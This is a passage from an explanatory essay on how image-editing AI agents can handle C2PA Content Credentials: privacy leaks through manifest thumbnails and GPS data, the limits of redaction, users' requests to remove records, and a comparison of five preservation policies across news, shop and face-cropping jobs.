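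In another example, a human rights organisation signs its ordinary footage openly and releases footage from a war zone anonymously. Both carry the signature of the same uncommon tool, so a government can link the anonymous footage to the organisation. WITNESS also warns that someone could collect many manifests and map a photographer's movements over months, even if each manifest reveals little.

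If the agent asks a time-stamping service to confirm when it signed a picture, the service may log the request. A viewer who checks the picture may leave a similar log entry on another server. WITNESS complains that C2PA's specifications give people no way to refuse this logging.

The WITNESS scenarios are fictional, but they require no unusual technology. The filmmaker, for example, could ask an agent to compress her clip for email, and it could keep the credentials without telling her.

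In *Due Diligence Actions*, C2PA replies that its workflows require no sensitive information, and that since version 2.0 the assertions it controls can't include explicit personal identification. This reply is fair but incomplete. In the filmmaker's case, the name comes from an identity extension outside those assertions, and a time and a GPS position can identify someone without a name. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that companies can override C2PA's privacy guidance when they build their products.

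Jacobo Castellanos, who presented the WITNESS report, called provenance a key tool for reclaiming trust and asked for systems that authenticate content while protecting the people who make it. This suggests that an agent should keep a picture's history but be much more careful with details about the person who made it.

### What a crop leaves behind

Suppose the harbour picture shows a dockworker who spoke to the photographer about smuggling. The photographer asks the agent to crop him out and shrink the rest for her website. The agent does so, and no trace of him remains in the pixels.

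If an agent removes someone from a photo but preserves its provenance, that person may still be visible in the file. The camera's manifest can include a thumbnail of the whole scene, and that manifest goes into the new file's manifest store. When the agent lists the original as an ingredient, its software may add another thumbnail. If an editor signed the picture between the camera and the agent, the editor's manifest may hold a third. Anyone who opens the web copy with c2patool could then see the person's face. The EXIF data can also expose it, since cameras often store a small preview there.

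A visitor may not even need c2patool. Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show thumbnails of a picture's inputs when possible, because an attacker can make a trivial change to a real photograph with an AI tool and then point to the AI label to discredit the whole picture. If viewers can see the original next to the edited version, they can judge that the change was trivial. But the same display would show the dockworker to anyone who clicked on the credentials.

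### What redaction can and can't remove

C2PA lets a tool redact the thumbnail in the camera's manifest, either by deleting it or by keeping its labelled container and filling it with zeros. The tool must list the assertions it removed, and C2PA strongly recommends that it also add a `c2pa.redacted` action. Because the list includes each assertion's label, a reader can see that the missing item was a thumbnail and decide whether removing it was reasonable.

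The open-source library already supports this. Sample code in docs.rs' *c2pa 0.83.0* finds a metadata assertion, removes it through an update manifest and records the presence of personal information as the reason. The photographer's agent would need a standard manifest instead, because it also crops the picture.

Redaction would let the agent keep the camera's signature on the harbour picture while removing the dockworker's face, but it has limits:

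- **It needs a signer.** The agent has to write a new manifest to declare the redaction. Without a certificate that viewers recognise, it is safer to drop the whole record.
- **It can't remove everything.** C2PA forbids redacting the list of actions, so a careless description such as "cropped out the dockworker" would stay for good once a later tool cites that manifest.
- **It doesn't hide the signer.** The certificate isn't an assertion. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, treats this as a separate problem. One of his examples is a photographer who wants to show that she works for a news agency without anyone, including the agency, being able to identify her from the picture.
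- **It affects only one copy.** If a repository has the camera's full manifest, a surviving watermark in the cropped picture could lead a viewer straight to the unredacted thumbnail. *Due Diligence Actions* recommends telling creators about this kind of trade-off before they use a repository.
- **It may leave something to guess from.** As Awan and Collomosse explain, the hash of the removed assertion stays in the signed claim. Someone who knows the rest of the assertion could try possible GPS positions until one produces the same hash. A square 20 kilometres across contains only 400 million one-metre squares, which a computer can work through quickly. Since version 1.1, C2PA has let tools mix random data into what they hash, which makes such guessing impractical if the random data stays secret.

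Redaction also weakens the record as evidence. If the photographer removes the location, she can no longer use the manifest to show that the picture comes from this harbour. As a compromise, Awan and Collomosse propose that the tool replace the exact position with a mathematical proof that it lies within a chosen distance of a public landmark. Their prototype created a 768-byte proof in 0.64 seconds on a laptop. But C2PA has no standard assertion for such proofs yet, and Awan and Collomosse warn that someone who could request many proofs with different landmarks might narrow down the position.

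### When the user wants the record gone

When an agent loses a manifest by accident, the user doesn't get to choose whether to keep it. If a photographer knows what the credentials contain and asks the agent to remove them, she has made that choice, and the agent should follow it. It shouldn't demand a reason, because she may need to keep the reason private. It can tell her in one sentence what will be lost and then remove the credentials.

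Users often ask an agent to "strip all the metadata". This includes the C2PA manifest, so the agent should remove it too, even if the user was thinking of GPS data. The agent should then mention that it also removed the Content Credentials and that the original still has them. If the user asked to remove only the location and the agent can sign the result, it should keep the rest of the provenance record.

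An agent should, however, refuse to remove credentials if the user wants an AI-generated picture to pass as a photograph. The user would be deceiving viewers and has no right to waive their interest in knowing where the picture came from. Most requests won't reveal a motive, and an agent that treated every privacy request as attempted fraud would be very frustrating to use. C2PA's rules offer a sensible compromise, because a tool can redact a person's details but not the action that records the AI origin.

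### Five policies on three jobs

A developer could have an agent ignore manifests, warn the user about a loss, ask before editing, preserve manifests by default, or refuse to deliver a picture if preservation fails. The table below applies these policies to a news photograph, a batch of 5,000 thumbnails for an online shop, and the picture with the dockworker cropped out.

| Policy | News photograph | 5,000 shop thumbnails | Face cropped out |
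|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The published copy loses its history and nobody knows | Almost no harm | The face stays hidden, by luck |
| Warn | The editor can still publish from the original | One line for the whole batch is enough | The face stays hidden and the user learns why the record is gone |
| Ask | Fine if the editor is there, but an overnight job stalls | Tolerable only as a single question at the start | Good, if the question mentions the thumbnails |
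| Preserve by default | The best result | Large files and thousands of signatures for little benefit | May publish the face |
| Refuse if preservation fails | The editor misses a deadline over a usable picture | The shop gets nothing | Blocks an edit that protects someone |

News photographs are the best case for preserving provenance by default. A photograph's history matters to readers, the newspaper can get a signing certificate, and an editor has little time to answer the agent's questions. If the signing service is down, the agent should deliver the picture with a warning. Refusing would delay the editor over a fault she can't fix, and she would probably resize the picture with another tool, which would drop the manifest without warning.

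The shop thumbnails are a poor case for preserving provenance by default. At 8 kilobytes each, the 5,000 pictures total 40 megabytes, and manifests the size of Fastly's would add at least 62.5 megabytes. Signing the pictures one after another through a remote service would take about 42 minutes if each signature took half a second.

The agent should first count how many of the 5,000 originals have a manifest. If none do, it has nothing to report. If some do, it can keep the originals and mention in one line that the thumbnails don't carry their credentials. It is better to have the credentials on the full-size product pictures, especially if some are AI-generated and a customer might mistake a rendered jacket for a photograph of the real one.

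Preserving provenance by default can do serious harm when a user crops out a face, because a thumbnail in the provenance record may still show it. The user may not say why she wants the crop, so a tool can reduce the danger by treating every crop the same way. It leaves out the ingredient thumbnail and redacts earlier thumbnails that show the removed area. If it can't do both, it drops the record and tells the user. Omitting thumbnails is the safer default because they can easily be shown later, while a face that has been published can't be recalled. However, viewers then can't see whether a crop was misleading, which matters in news, so an editor who wants readers to see the full frame can turn the thumbnails back on.

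An agent can handle all three jobs reasonably well if it preserves provenance by default, follows this rule for crops, and warns the user whenever it drops a record, with small thumbnails exempt. Asking the user works best for the few pictures where the agent has a specific reason to worry, because users who were asked every time would soon click "yes" without reading.

### Who should act

Library authors could help many programs at once. A library has no certificate and shouldn't sign anything for its users, but it could warn them when credentials will be lost. Pillow could set a flag in the `info` dictionary, which survives a resize, and issue a warning on saving. libvips would first have to read the segments it now skips. A warning is better than an error because an error would break thousands of programs that make thumbnails and don't need credentials.

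Tool providers, who supply the resizing commands, sandboxes and signing services that agents call, can do more to preserve provenance because they control the edit and can hold a signing key. If a resizing tool validated the original, handled thumbnails properly and signed the result, each agent wouldn't have to work out those steps itself. C2PA advises buyers to ask vendors which default settings apply credentials "without relying on individual users". The same reasoning applies to a model, which may preserve the manifest on one job and lose it on the next.

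Agent developers are in the best position overall because they choose the tools, can apply for a certificate, and decide what the agent must check before it reports success. Unlike library authors, they also know whether their customers run newsrooms or online shops. A developer who does nothing else should add the check for a manifest and the line in the final message, because these need no certificate and work with the libraries that agents already use.

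The model can't make up for a missing certificate, and a developer shouldn't rely on it to perform a routine check every time. But unlike the tools, it has access to the conversation. If the photographer mentioned an hour ago that a dockworker is afraid of losing his job, and now wants him removed from the photo, the model has enough information to connect the two and leave the camera's record out of the web copy.
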